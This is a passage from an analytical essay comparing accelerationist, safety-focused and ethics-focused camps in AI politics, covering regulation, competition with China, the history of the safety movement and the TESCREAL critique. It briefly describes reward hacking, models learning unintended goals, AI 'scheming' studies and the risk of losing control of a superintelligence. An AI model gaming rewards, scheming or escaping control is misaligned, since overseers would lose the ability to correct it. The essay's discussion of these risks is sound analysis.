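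The gap between d/acc and the Tech Right has since widened. In January 2025, Buterin proposed legal liability for those who develop, deploy or use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause", built into industrial hardware, that could cut available computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025).

### The cost of delay

Andreessen writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder". The argument assumes that AI will save many lives, that slower development would postpone this, and that whoever causes the delay is responsible for the deaths in the meantime. The second assumption has precedents. Buterin points to the slow approval of Covid tests and vaccines, and complains that regulators treat a few deaths in an experiment as a tragedy and many deaths from delayed treatment as a statistic.

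However, a delay would lose only some of AI's benefits, while extinction would lose all of them. If the benefits arrived evenly over the next hundred years, for example, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of them. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5–10% on average, so a reduction of more than one point is at least conceivable.

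Accelerationists can reply that nobody has shown that a year of delay would make AI that much safer. This is a serious reply, because time helps only if someone uses it well, but it leaves open how much harm a delay would do. The White House plan itself says that the bottleneck is slow adoption, especially in fields such as healthcare, and not necessarily the supply of models. If so, a hospital could save more lives by using existing models than a laboratory could by training the next one sooner. Adoption can't supply a cure that requires a better model, so waiting would still do some harm, though less than the word "murder" implies, and the amount would differ from one use of AI to another.

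The accelerationist argument can even favour restraint. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends slower frontier development on accelerationist grounds, with the slogan "slow AI is smooth AI and smooth AI is fast AI."

### Regulation as protection for incumbents

Accelerationists argue that regulation can favor large companies because complying with it has fixed costs. A company with thousands of employees can hire lawyers and auditors, while a start-up may have to give up a product. Large companies may therefore ask for rules that hurt their rivals more, and economists call the result regulatory capture. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", in a passage that the White House plan quotes. Schneier and Sanders, who are not accelerationists, raised the same worry about Altman and Zuckerberg.

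The argument is strongest against licences, which would let officials decide who may compete. It is weaker against the laws states have passed, because New York's revenue threshold exempts nearly every start-up and the cost of computing already keeps most companies from developing frontier models.

The behaviour of the large companies also only partly fits the argument. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of regulation, as the argument predicts. But Gage reports that OpenAI's president and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main super PAC against regulation, as much as Andreessen or Horowitz gave. If regulation simply protected incumbents, OpenAI, one of the largest, would have little reason to let its president fight it.

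Accelerationists can answer that legislators may lower the threshold later, and that an office created to collect reports will look for more to do. In New York, a proposal to expand the state's first law came before that law had taken effect. These concerns are a reason to write thresholds carefully and to help smaller developers directly. The Action Plan proposes some direct help, through cheaper access to computing power and openly released models that start-ups can adapt.

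### Fear of state power

Accelerationists distrust government partly because they think regulators know too little to regulate well. Jezos and bayeslord think that regulators steer a chaotic system with models simple enough for a human to understand, and that even total surveillance would not make this work. Andreessen reaches the same conclusion from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers and never reaches central authorities. Accelerationists also worry that a government that can approve or forbid AI models might use that power to control what people read and say.

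Both worries also apply to companies. A frontier developer makes decisions for millions of people it knows little about, and Buterin's five-person board would be no more accountable than a ministry. Accelerationists usually reply that customers can leave a company but not a state. This is true while there are several good competitors, but being able to leave does little to protect people who were never customers from a company's mistakes.

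Events in 2026 tested the idea that people are safer from the state when there is less regulation. With no general AI law in place, officials used export controls in June, which kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). The government then managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives at frontier companies now considered this improvised control more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. They wanted formal rules. A statute gives the government power, but it also sets out when officials may act and lets a company challenge them in court.

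An accelerationist could draw the opposite lesson and argue that officials should lose control over exports too. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability, under which people sue over harm that a product has caused, than through a system of approvals. Liability doesn't require a regulator to predict the future, but it does require an identifiable victim and a company that can pay, and there might be neither after a catastrophe.

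### Competition with China

This argument has had the most effect on policy. The argument is that the country with the leading AI systems will set global standards and gain lasting military and economic power, that China is close enough to take the lead, and that regulation would slow America down. It also depends on the assumption that the world is better off if America wins. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, officials considered requiring a 90-day review before companies could release frontier models. Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and that China could catch up.

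How risky a review would be depends on the size of America's lead. A White House spokesman told Basu that the lead had widened under Trump. If so, the country could spend three months on testing with less risk of falling behind. The Tech Right's wish to sell advanced chips to China is also hard to reconcile with the claim that losing would be a disaster, although its members argue that sales would make other countries dependent on American technology.

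A deeper objection is that being first helps only if the winner can control what it has built. Buterin also asks whether an accelerationist must be an "America maximalist", who trusts both the present and all future American governments with the strongest technology. The accelerationists' best reply is that a pause by one side does not stop the other. When the heads of several leading AI companies backed a slower pace in September 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea, according to Parekh. This is a good reason not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to reject incident reports or outside audits, which take much less time than a pause. It also gives both governments a reason to negotiate.

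### Fair description and caricature

Critics often describe the whole camp based on its most extreme texts. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, defines AI accelerationism as the idea that AI development should speed up "without restraint" to bring about radical social change. It contrasts this with a "public interest AI" that is more equitable, sustainable and democratically accountable, and that serves public values as well as private interests.

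This description is mostly fair to e/acc. Andreessen calls stagnation an enemy and lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign to demoralise society. The description fits the wider camp less well. The Action Plan includes sections on evaluating models, making them easier to interpret and control, and guarding against biological threats. Sacks wants courts to make companies pay for harm, and Buterin would slow some technologies down. Accelerationists also don't think that they are defending private interests against public ones. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to society.

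Prospect makes Andreessen's manifesto sound harsher than it is. It says he condemns people who worry about "trust and safety" or "tech ethics" for a "nihilistic wish" for more suffering and death, but those phrases come from different passages. The "nihilistic wish" describes deceleration and depopulation, and Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. However, he also calls preventable deaths murder, so readers have reason to take the manifesto personally.

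Critics also commonly charge that e/acc would be content with a universe of unconscious machines, which *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, an opponent's essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects as entirely false. Jezos wants consciousness to spread and expects unconscious intelligence to lose out to conscious kinds. That prediction may be wrong, and the notes offer only evolutionary reasoning for it. Critics have a stronger case when they say that the doctrine gives the human species no special protection.

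Some critics question the investors' motives. Techdirt claimed in a headline that their support for Trump "Was Always About Access & Power". Their seats on the science council certainly give them access, but don't reveal what Andreessen believed in 2024. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, is right that the manifesto is political, and readers can check this against the text. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "not a political philosophy", then names socialism, statism and central planning as enemies.

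*Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want* (Aronoff, 2026) reflects how little the September accord demands. But after the export controls and the threats over a slowdown, companies were hardly free to do whatever they wanted.

Leicht (2026), a sympathetic critic, argues in *Failing the Future* that because the camp's political operation has stalled regulation without offering a policy of its own, others will write the laws when a serious incident or an angry electorate demands them. Leicht distinguishes the "zealots" from a larger group who want the benefits of advanced AI soon and would accept some regulation to get them.

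### Who should decide

The three kinds of accelerationists disagree about who should govern AI. Jezos and bayeslord trust a process that nobody directs. The investors and their allies in government leave most choices to developers. The Action Plan says that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and Sacks took the same view of safety in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The plan does consult "the public at large", but about which federal regulations hinder AI. In a post quoted in ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

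Andreessen would say that the public already decides through what it buys. A seller that loses its customers must change or close. This gives the public real influence, since customers can push down prices, force a bad product off the market and switch to a more careful developer.

Customer choice has limited influence over the most important decisions at the frontier, because customers choose among models that companies have already trained. A large business has more say than a household, and the government is also a major buyer. An analyst quoted by ABC News put American defence spending on autonomous systems and AI at $13.5 billion. But people who might lose their jobs to AI, or be harmed by a model that someone else uses, have no purchase to withhold. Even if Nordhaus's estimate holds for AI, it doesn't show that these people have any influence, since a person can gain from a decision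 without any power to change it.

Markets also give people no way to register an objection. Buterin met this problem while advising Gitcoin, which divides money among projects according to how many people donate to them and how much. Donors had no way to signal that a project was harmful, only that it was good for the public, so Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to respond to harms together than to reward benefits, which is why even democratic organisations often leave decisions about harms to a central board. He wants a more democratic alternative to rule by companies or states, but d/acc does not yet include a way for the public to refuse a frontier model.

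Step 2 of the critics' argument therefore holds for accelerationists on training, pace and release, though not on products and prices. Outsiders can still influence the camp through elections, because its policies depend on politicians who need votes. Leicht advises accelerationists to support a law that provides outside oversight of AI companies and help for workers, so that moderate candidates have something to defend in 2028, but expects the camp's most committed funders to refuse.

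## The safety-focused camp

The safety-focused camp fears that a company will build an AI system it cannot control, a mistake that customers could not correct by switching to a competitor. For about two decades, most of the camp tried to prevent this through research and contacts with powerful people. Many of its members have turned to the public only since 2025.

### From an email list to two public appeals

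Besides Yudkowsky, the Extropians' email list included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. A separate list, SL4, began in February 2000 for ideas that most people would find too shocking to think about clearly. A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the biggest of these ideas was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most tasks. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous by default. He had only recently been trying to bring it about. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would not necessarily follow human morality.

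The essays that later drew people to LessWrong were mainly about how to reason better, according to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025). Money and recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good. Effective altruists at first worked largely on causes such as malaria nets, but many came to see preventing human extinction as a moral priority because it would also protect future generations. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the movement's main funder, made AI safety a focus in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

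In the same year, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated the worry as a set of engineering problems. Researchers could now work on AI safety without taking a position on whether AI might end the world. Roytburg and Miller list the paper's five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system when they can't check all of its work.

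One of the camp's two public appeals in 2023 was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but no laboratory stopped. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected them to. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause, but competition kept them from pausing.

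The second appeal, on 30 May, was the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed. No leader from Meta had signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). None of the three chief executives is among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed for the pause letter. The difference is understandable, since signing the letter would have meant calling on their own companies to stop work, while the statement contained no specific demands.

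### Why frontier AI might be a special danger

The basic argument is that more intelligent beings tend to outcompete less intelligent ones, as humans outcompeted mastodons. Landau-Taylor, who rejects the camp's strategy, breaks the argument into these premises:

- superintelligence is possible, and people could build it in practice;
- it would be more or less all-powerful compared with humans;
- it would be "unfriendly" to humanity by default;
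- a very difficult engineering effort could align it with human values;
- current research methods can produce it;
- recent chatbots are a major step towards it.

Landau-Taylor thinks the premises range from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven". But the argument for caution does not need all of them, since a system could do catastrophic damage without being all-powerful. The premise about alignment is a reason for hope, because the danger would be greater if alignment were impossible. Events have given the last two premises some support. In the 2010s, Christiano took seriously the idea that developers could reach AGI without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence. Ngo (2026) finds in *What just happened?* that progress since then has borne this out.

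Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Developers shape a model's goals by rewarding some behaviour rather than writing the goals line by line, so the model might learn something they didn't intend that happens to earn the same rewards. It is an open question whether such errors would stay small in a very capable system. The camp argues for acting early because nobody may get a second attempt. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and engineers fix it, but people who had lost control of a superintelligence might be unable to fix anything. This is why the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to show beforehand that a system was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", while an accelerationist such as Sacks would let courts assign blame afterwards.

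### Building AI in order to make it safe

People who accept this argument still disagree about whether to work at the frontier themselves. Those in favour say that researchers need powerful models to study, that someone less careful would otherwise build them, and that America must stay ahead of China. Anthropic gave the first reason in its earliest paper, which described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a direct attack on the alignment problem. Anthropic argued that earlier researchers could be excused for doing speculative work because no capable general system existed at the time.

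Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, objects that Anthropic was creating an assistant rather than making an existing one safer. Ngo describes a similar pattern at all three companies. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The researchers hoped it would lead to better ways of supervising AI, but it also made chatbots pleasant to use. Several researchers joined OpenAI's WebGPT project because they expected a model that could look things up to be more honest, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and persuaded colleagues there to take large language models seriously.

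Christiano, who worked on the feedback method at OpenAI, has replied that it mattered little to ChatGPT's success, because training on examples of good dialogue would have had a similar effect. Ngo disputes this by citing an OpenAI experiment in which raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a model with 175 billion that had learned only from examples. However, another researcher pointed out that the smaller model had been trained to please raters and may have learned their particular tastes.

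Another argument for building sooner is that it avoids what the camp calls an overhang. If one ingredient of progress lags behind the others, it may later catch up in a sudden and dangerous jump, so it is better to make the easy improvements now. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this argument to justify faster work on algorithms, more investment and better public understanding of AI, which leaves hardly any ingredient to hold progress back later. Progress also builds on itself, so taking one step earlier usually brings the next one forward too.

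Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT and for standing up to the Trump administration. But Anthropic now advances the frontier, and Ngo notes that no employee has publicly resigned over this change. Ngo has strong feelings about former colleagues and has withdrawn one accusation, that Amodei refused to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. We may never know clearly whether Anthropic has made the world safer, because nobody can rerun the past decade without it. Under each argument for building frontier AI, the builders themselves judge whether they are careful enough.

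A reply to Ngo suggests why the builders came to dominate. In early 2023, a small research group decided not to publish its ideas for making language models more capable. It received almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. People who hold back become less visible, while those who join a frontier company and later criticise it find a large audience.

### The main criticisms

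Critics charge that the camp helped start the race it fears, and the camp's personal ties to AI companies are well documented. Landau-Taylor recounts that Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at an institute event and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference a few months before they helped found OpenAI. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, then run by Holden Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. Anthropic later took $500 million from FTX, effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company.

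The best reply is that others would have built these systems anyway. Ngo accepts part of this reply, and rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, because computing was getting cheaper for everyone. The reply weakens the charge that the camp caused frontier AI, but it is less convincing against the charge that the camp sped up its arrival, since the camp supplied early money, researchers and a belief that the rewards would be enormous.

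The camp also depends on a few funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer, an online publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient is also its main funder. Grant-makers, non-profit researchers and company staff are often friends, former colleagues or couples, which makes it harder for them to criticise one another. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers for a "misguided" surge of interest in one research method. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that close networks and shared jargon gave a small group a large influence on policy and created a risk of groupthink.

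Defenders can point out that government agencies had little interest in this research, so effective altruists were not crowding out other funders. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes the field as expanding into governance and the safety of whole systems in response to complaints about its uniformity. Critics also sometimes exaggerate. Landau-Taylor writes that the household of Karnofsky and his wife, Daniela Amodei, "controls" Anthropic, but she is one of the seven co-founders, who share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

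A more political complaint is that the camp worked through insiders and kept the public out. *Designing the DIP*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to ban superintelligence, accuses Open Philanthropy of placing trusted people in companies and governments. For example, Open Philanthropy spent more than $80 million on a think tank that put several fellows into the Department of Commerce under President Biden. ControlAI also complains that Amodei and Christiano left extinction out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though they discussed it at length in less public places. The omission alone is weak evidence of deceit, because a technical paper need not cover every reason for the work.

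The insiders were discreet because they feared that publicity would start a race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* grants that this fear was not paranoid, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped to inspire OpenAI. But the fear gave them at least as much reason to be discreet with investors as with voters, and investors heard the message first.

Critics also find the camp's arguments too theoretical. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the camp has no standard argument or single text to answer. They were defending their own company against claims that its work would destroy the world. Without an agreed text, defenders can retreat from one version of an argument to another, though this does not make the argument false. Defenders of the early theory usually say that no capable general models existed to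 experiment on. That defence no longer applies now that such models exist, and even experiments don't entirely remove the problem. Transformer cites researchers who compare some studies of AI "scheming" with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists saw what they hoped to find.

### What seventeen experts said

Many of these complaints also come from inside the camp. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a series of 17 interviews from about 2024, the interviewer asked safety experts whether their community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. Their main answers were:

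| Mistake | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much abstract argument and too little evidence | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to the leading companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |
| Underrating public outreach and policy | 3 |

These counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. They can also overlap, since one person could raise several complaints, and the 17 were not a representative sample. The interviews only partly support Transformer's case for a broader movement. The experts who called the field insular mostly meant that it ignored other specialists: AI ethicists, academic computer scientists and social scientists. Two objected to jargon that puts outsiders off. Only three of the 17 said the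 field had neglected the public and policy.

A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* noticed that the experts' list of faults seemed to come from two groups complaining about each other. One wanted the field to be less theoretical, less extreme and less keen on a pause. The other wanted it to be more independent of the companies and more involved in policy. Daniel Filan, for instance, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all had founders who were very worried about climate change. Another expert thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT gave the world experience of AI and drew policymakers' attention to it.

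### Three explanations of what went wrong

The Transformer essay blames a belief among safety advocates that a small group of very clever people could save the world without anyone's help or permission. While these advocates talked to one another, industry lobbyists and populist politicians reached the public. The essay proposes working with people who are worried about jobs, children or data centres, and presenting the loss of human control as an extension of those worries. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First warns that Congress will legislate in response to whichever organised groups turn up. Anton Leicht, whom the essay also quotes, fears that such a movement would drop the issue of existential risk.

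Landau-Taylor thinks the camp inspired entrepreneurs to try to build superintelligence by spreading the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful. In 2013, he asked two of the movement's leaders about this danger, and both agreed it was plausible. He predicts that governments will make the same mistake if the camp convinces them, funding military AI instead of stopping the research. He adds that delay is useless if institutions are getting worse, because a less competent government would face the same problem later.

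His argument about delay overlooks that most advocates want the time for technical research, which accumulates even under bad governments. A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* adds that slower development would leave more time to learn from smaller accidents. The prediction about governments has held up better, since Washington did come to treat AI as a race. But accelerationist officials like Sacks led that policy, so its adoption does little to show that safety advocates caused it.

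In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) gives almost the opposite explanation, that advocates told too few people. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign plan, says that organisations avoided talking about extinction because they wanted to look respectable. They worried about the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme, even though most politicians had never heard of superintelligence. There was always a more comfortable way to help. An investor could back Anthropic, an engineer could join a company's safety team, and a policy specialist could work at a think tank that rarely mentioned extinction. Alfour calls this pattern a "spectre" because nobody planned it.

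Landau-Taylor and Alfour disagree less than they seem to, because the camp spoke differently to different audiences. In the 2010s it was frank with technology founders and donors, who could build AI, but much more guarded with legislators, who could restrain it. On this reading, the race to build AI and the ignorance of politicians both came from the camp's choice of audience. Transformer and Alfour agree that the camp should have spoken to more people, but Transformer would start with people's existing worries and Alfour with extinction.

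### The turn to the public

In a February 2026 survey for a summit on existential security, AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance first among their priorities, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Yudkowsky had already changed his approach. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers, and Soares toured to promote it. On the book's website, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* argues that people notice when a campaigner hides the real concern behind a more acceptable one, and that honest conversations about superintelligence go better.

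ControlAI offers the most specific evidence for this. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year, and 112 had backed its campaign for binding regulation, according to Alfour. The House of Lords held two debates that January, on extinction risk from AI and on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. This record refutes the advice that politicians would refuse to discuss the subject, but it is weaker evidence that they will act. A commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112, and noted that 33 had signed a seemingly unrelated parliamentary motion on AI that same month. The commenter looked up five and found that one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Signing a statement is also much easier for a politician than voting for a law that powerful companies oppose.

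In the same month, Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. The meeting was notable because Sanders's main political theme is the unaccountable power of billionaires, while MIRI had spent decades treating mass persuasion as a distraction. Transformer reported that a March protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One demand was that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did. Such a conditional promise answers the problem Tegmark had described, but it is hard to rally people around.

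Campaigners also risk being linked to violence, as researchers seldom did. On 10 April, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group, which condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks, when clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories, words he said he regretted. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate campaigning have not led to comparable violence. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because few climate campaigners say that a handful of companies may soon kill everyone.

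### Does the camp want the public to decide?

The pause letter said that decisions about whether to automate all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It proposed that laboratories and independent experts write the safety rules, with more experts to audit them, and that governments intervene if the companies would not pause. The public would have time to adapt but no role in drafting or approving the rules.

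People who work inside companies offer the public a smaller role. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects that developers' frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous came from internal design rather than democratic deliberation. Even *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which calls for more advocacy, is aimed at only the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will decide how much political will there is.

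ControlAI comes closest to wanting the public to decide. It calls earlier plans secretive and undemocratic, and wants to equip people to "take their own stance". Yet the first step in its *Direct Institutional Plan* is to design the policies, and the second is to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process. The plan's goal is national laws against developing superintelligence and an international agreement to enforce them. Campaigning for a fixed goal is ordinary democratic politics, and legislators can still refuse. But ControlAI does not explain how the plan would change if informed citizens preferred public ownership of AI, or a slower schedule with protection for workers.

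Campaigners have a principled reason to keep the goal fixed. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a majority in one country has no right to accept that risk for the minority, or for people abroad who had no vote. Many people who worry about AI would agree. But experts disagree about the probability, and someone has to decide whose estimate to act on.

Step 2 of the critics' argument therefore holds for the part of the camp that builds AI or advises those who do, but only partly for the campaigners. The ban they want would greatly increase public influence by moving the decision to train a superintelligence from company boards to legislatures, which voters can replace. Until the campaigners also let the public help choose their demands, however, they are asking it to support a decision they have already made.

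## The ethics-focused camp

The ethics-focused camp starts with the people AI systems have already harmed and asks who had the power to prevent it. It should therefore be the most likely of the three camps to give the public a share in decisions. But it knows most about harms from systems already in use, and the main decisions about frontier AI are made before a system is in use.

### From biased systems to opposition to AI

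The camp grew out of research on particular systems with identifiable victims, beginning with work on facial recognition and sentencing that Justen describes. *Whose Safety?* lists some of the studies that followed. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that face-analysis systems made more mistakes with some combinations of skin colour and sex than with others. A year later, another team found that an algorithm used in health care referred too few Black patients.

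These researchers met and published regularly at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Institutes such as AI Now turned their findings into policy proposals. Others worked inside the companies. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell helped develop model cards, now common across the industry, where users can read what a model is for and how well it performs.

In 2020, Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. According to Justen and *Whose Safety?*, Google fired her. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes in *Against TESCREALISM* that she threatened to resign unless Google met her demands, and that Google accepted her resignation. Either way, a leading critic no longer worked inside a company that was building large language models. She then founded DAIR.

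The camp had the most influence in Washington under President Biden. In 2022, a White House office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force. Justen describes it as inspired by the camp's work. No one in the camp holds a position of power in Trump's White House.

The ethics-focused camp has merged into a broader, left-leaning opposition to AI, which Justen calls "Bluesky AI" after the social network where much of it gathers. The older concerns about bias and the treatment of data workers remain, and newer members have added concerns about copyright, AI's use of water and energy, and its effect on critical thinking. Justen finds that people in this group tend to despise AI products more than those who think AI may end the world, many of whom happily ride in driverless taxis. The camp's demands have changed as a result. People who audit a biased system want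 its owner to repair it, while many of the newer opponents would rather the system did not exist.

### Power and the people affected

Most of the camp agrees that harm depends on who builds and uses a system, whom they use it on, and whether those people can object, as well as on the model itself. The same face-recognition model that unlocks a phone can lead to a wrongful arrest when the police use it.

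This is why the camp objects to describing AGI as inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that such language makes decisions by particular firms and investors look like a stage of history that nobody chose and nobody can reasonably oppose. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp similarly complain that the debate assumes superintelligence is coming and turns to how to align it. They argue that people should instead be asking what kinds of AI they want and who should develop them.

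Worry about the centralisation of power extends well beyond the camp. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Centralisation of power came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The camp begins with the people a system affects. AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots' safeguards against misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. A developer testing the same safeguards in California could easily miss this failure. AlgorithmWatch also investigates the working conditions of people who train AI and the effects of data centres on nearby communities.

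Starting with affected people can reveal harms that nobody at the company thought to look for. It works less well for dangers that have not yet happened or that would affect everyone at once. Even the camp's usual list of present harms may reflect the concerns of rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither this list nor talk of extinction adequately describes what AI may do in the global South. It cites the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before large language models.

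### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a historical explanation for why so much money and talent goes into frontier AI. They trace the ambition to build AGI to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to redesign themselves;
- Extropianism, an early organised form of transhumanism;
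- singularitarianism, which expects runaway technological progress, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, to transform the world;
- cosmism, which expects humans to merge with machines and spread through space;
- rationalism, the community that formed around LessWrong;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes the dispute between accelerationists and "doomers" as one within a shared worldview. Both sides imagine that AGI could bring abundance, immortality and trillions of people living among the stars, but they disagree about how likely it is to kill everyone before that happens.

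Gebru and Torres also make a moral argument in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and say that racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among those who pursue it. They argue that these people use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to escape responsibility for the harm their systems do.

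Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, reporting about financial ties between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The evidence includes the early transhumanist Julian Huxley's presidency of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and an old email to the Extropians' list in which Nick Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence. Bostrom apologised for a slur in the email but, according to Torres, did not retract the claim. The financial ties include those of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later called for a pause.

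Bentham's Bulldog calls the argument from ancestry a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from. Effective altruism owes its main ideas to philosophers such as Peter Singer, and many of its members know little about cosmism or Extropianism. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* accuses Torres of quoting selectively. In one passage, Bostrom described what followed "for standard utilitarians", but Torres omitted those words, making the conclusion look like Bostrom's own.

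Brennan, a more sympathetic critic, agrees in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label draws attention to assumptions Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most policies but whose shared belief in elections and free speech would stand out to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. The Truthdig article encourages this by defining a "TESCREAList" as anyone "linked to" more than one of the ideologies.

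The thesis is convincing about social history, since people who wanted to build AGI and people who feared it did meet on the same email lists and take money from the same donors. It is a much weaker guide to what someone on a safety team believes today, and it cannot show whether an advanced system would escape human control. People who share a premise can also favor different policies. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) observes that longtermism can motivate both warnings about existential risk and the pursuit of AGI.

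Gebru and Torres have a better argument that does not depend on history. Engineers can test a system against the job it is meant to do, but a system meant to do everything has no complete set of tests. Gebru and Torres therefore conclude that developers should build well-defined systems for particular purposes. Developers of general models do test for specific dangers, but only those someone has thought of. Many safety researchers share this worry.

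### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

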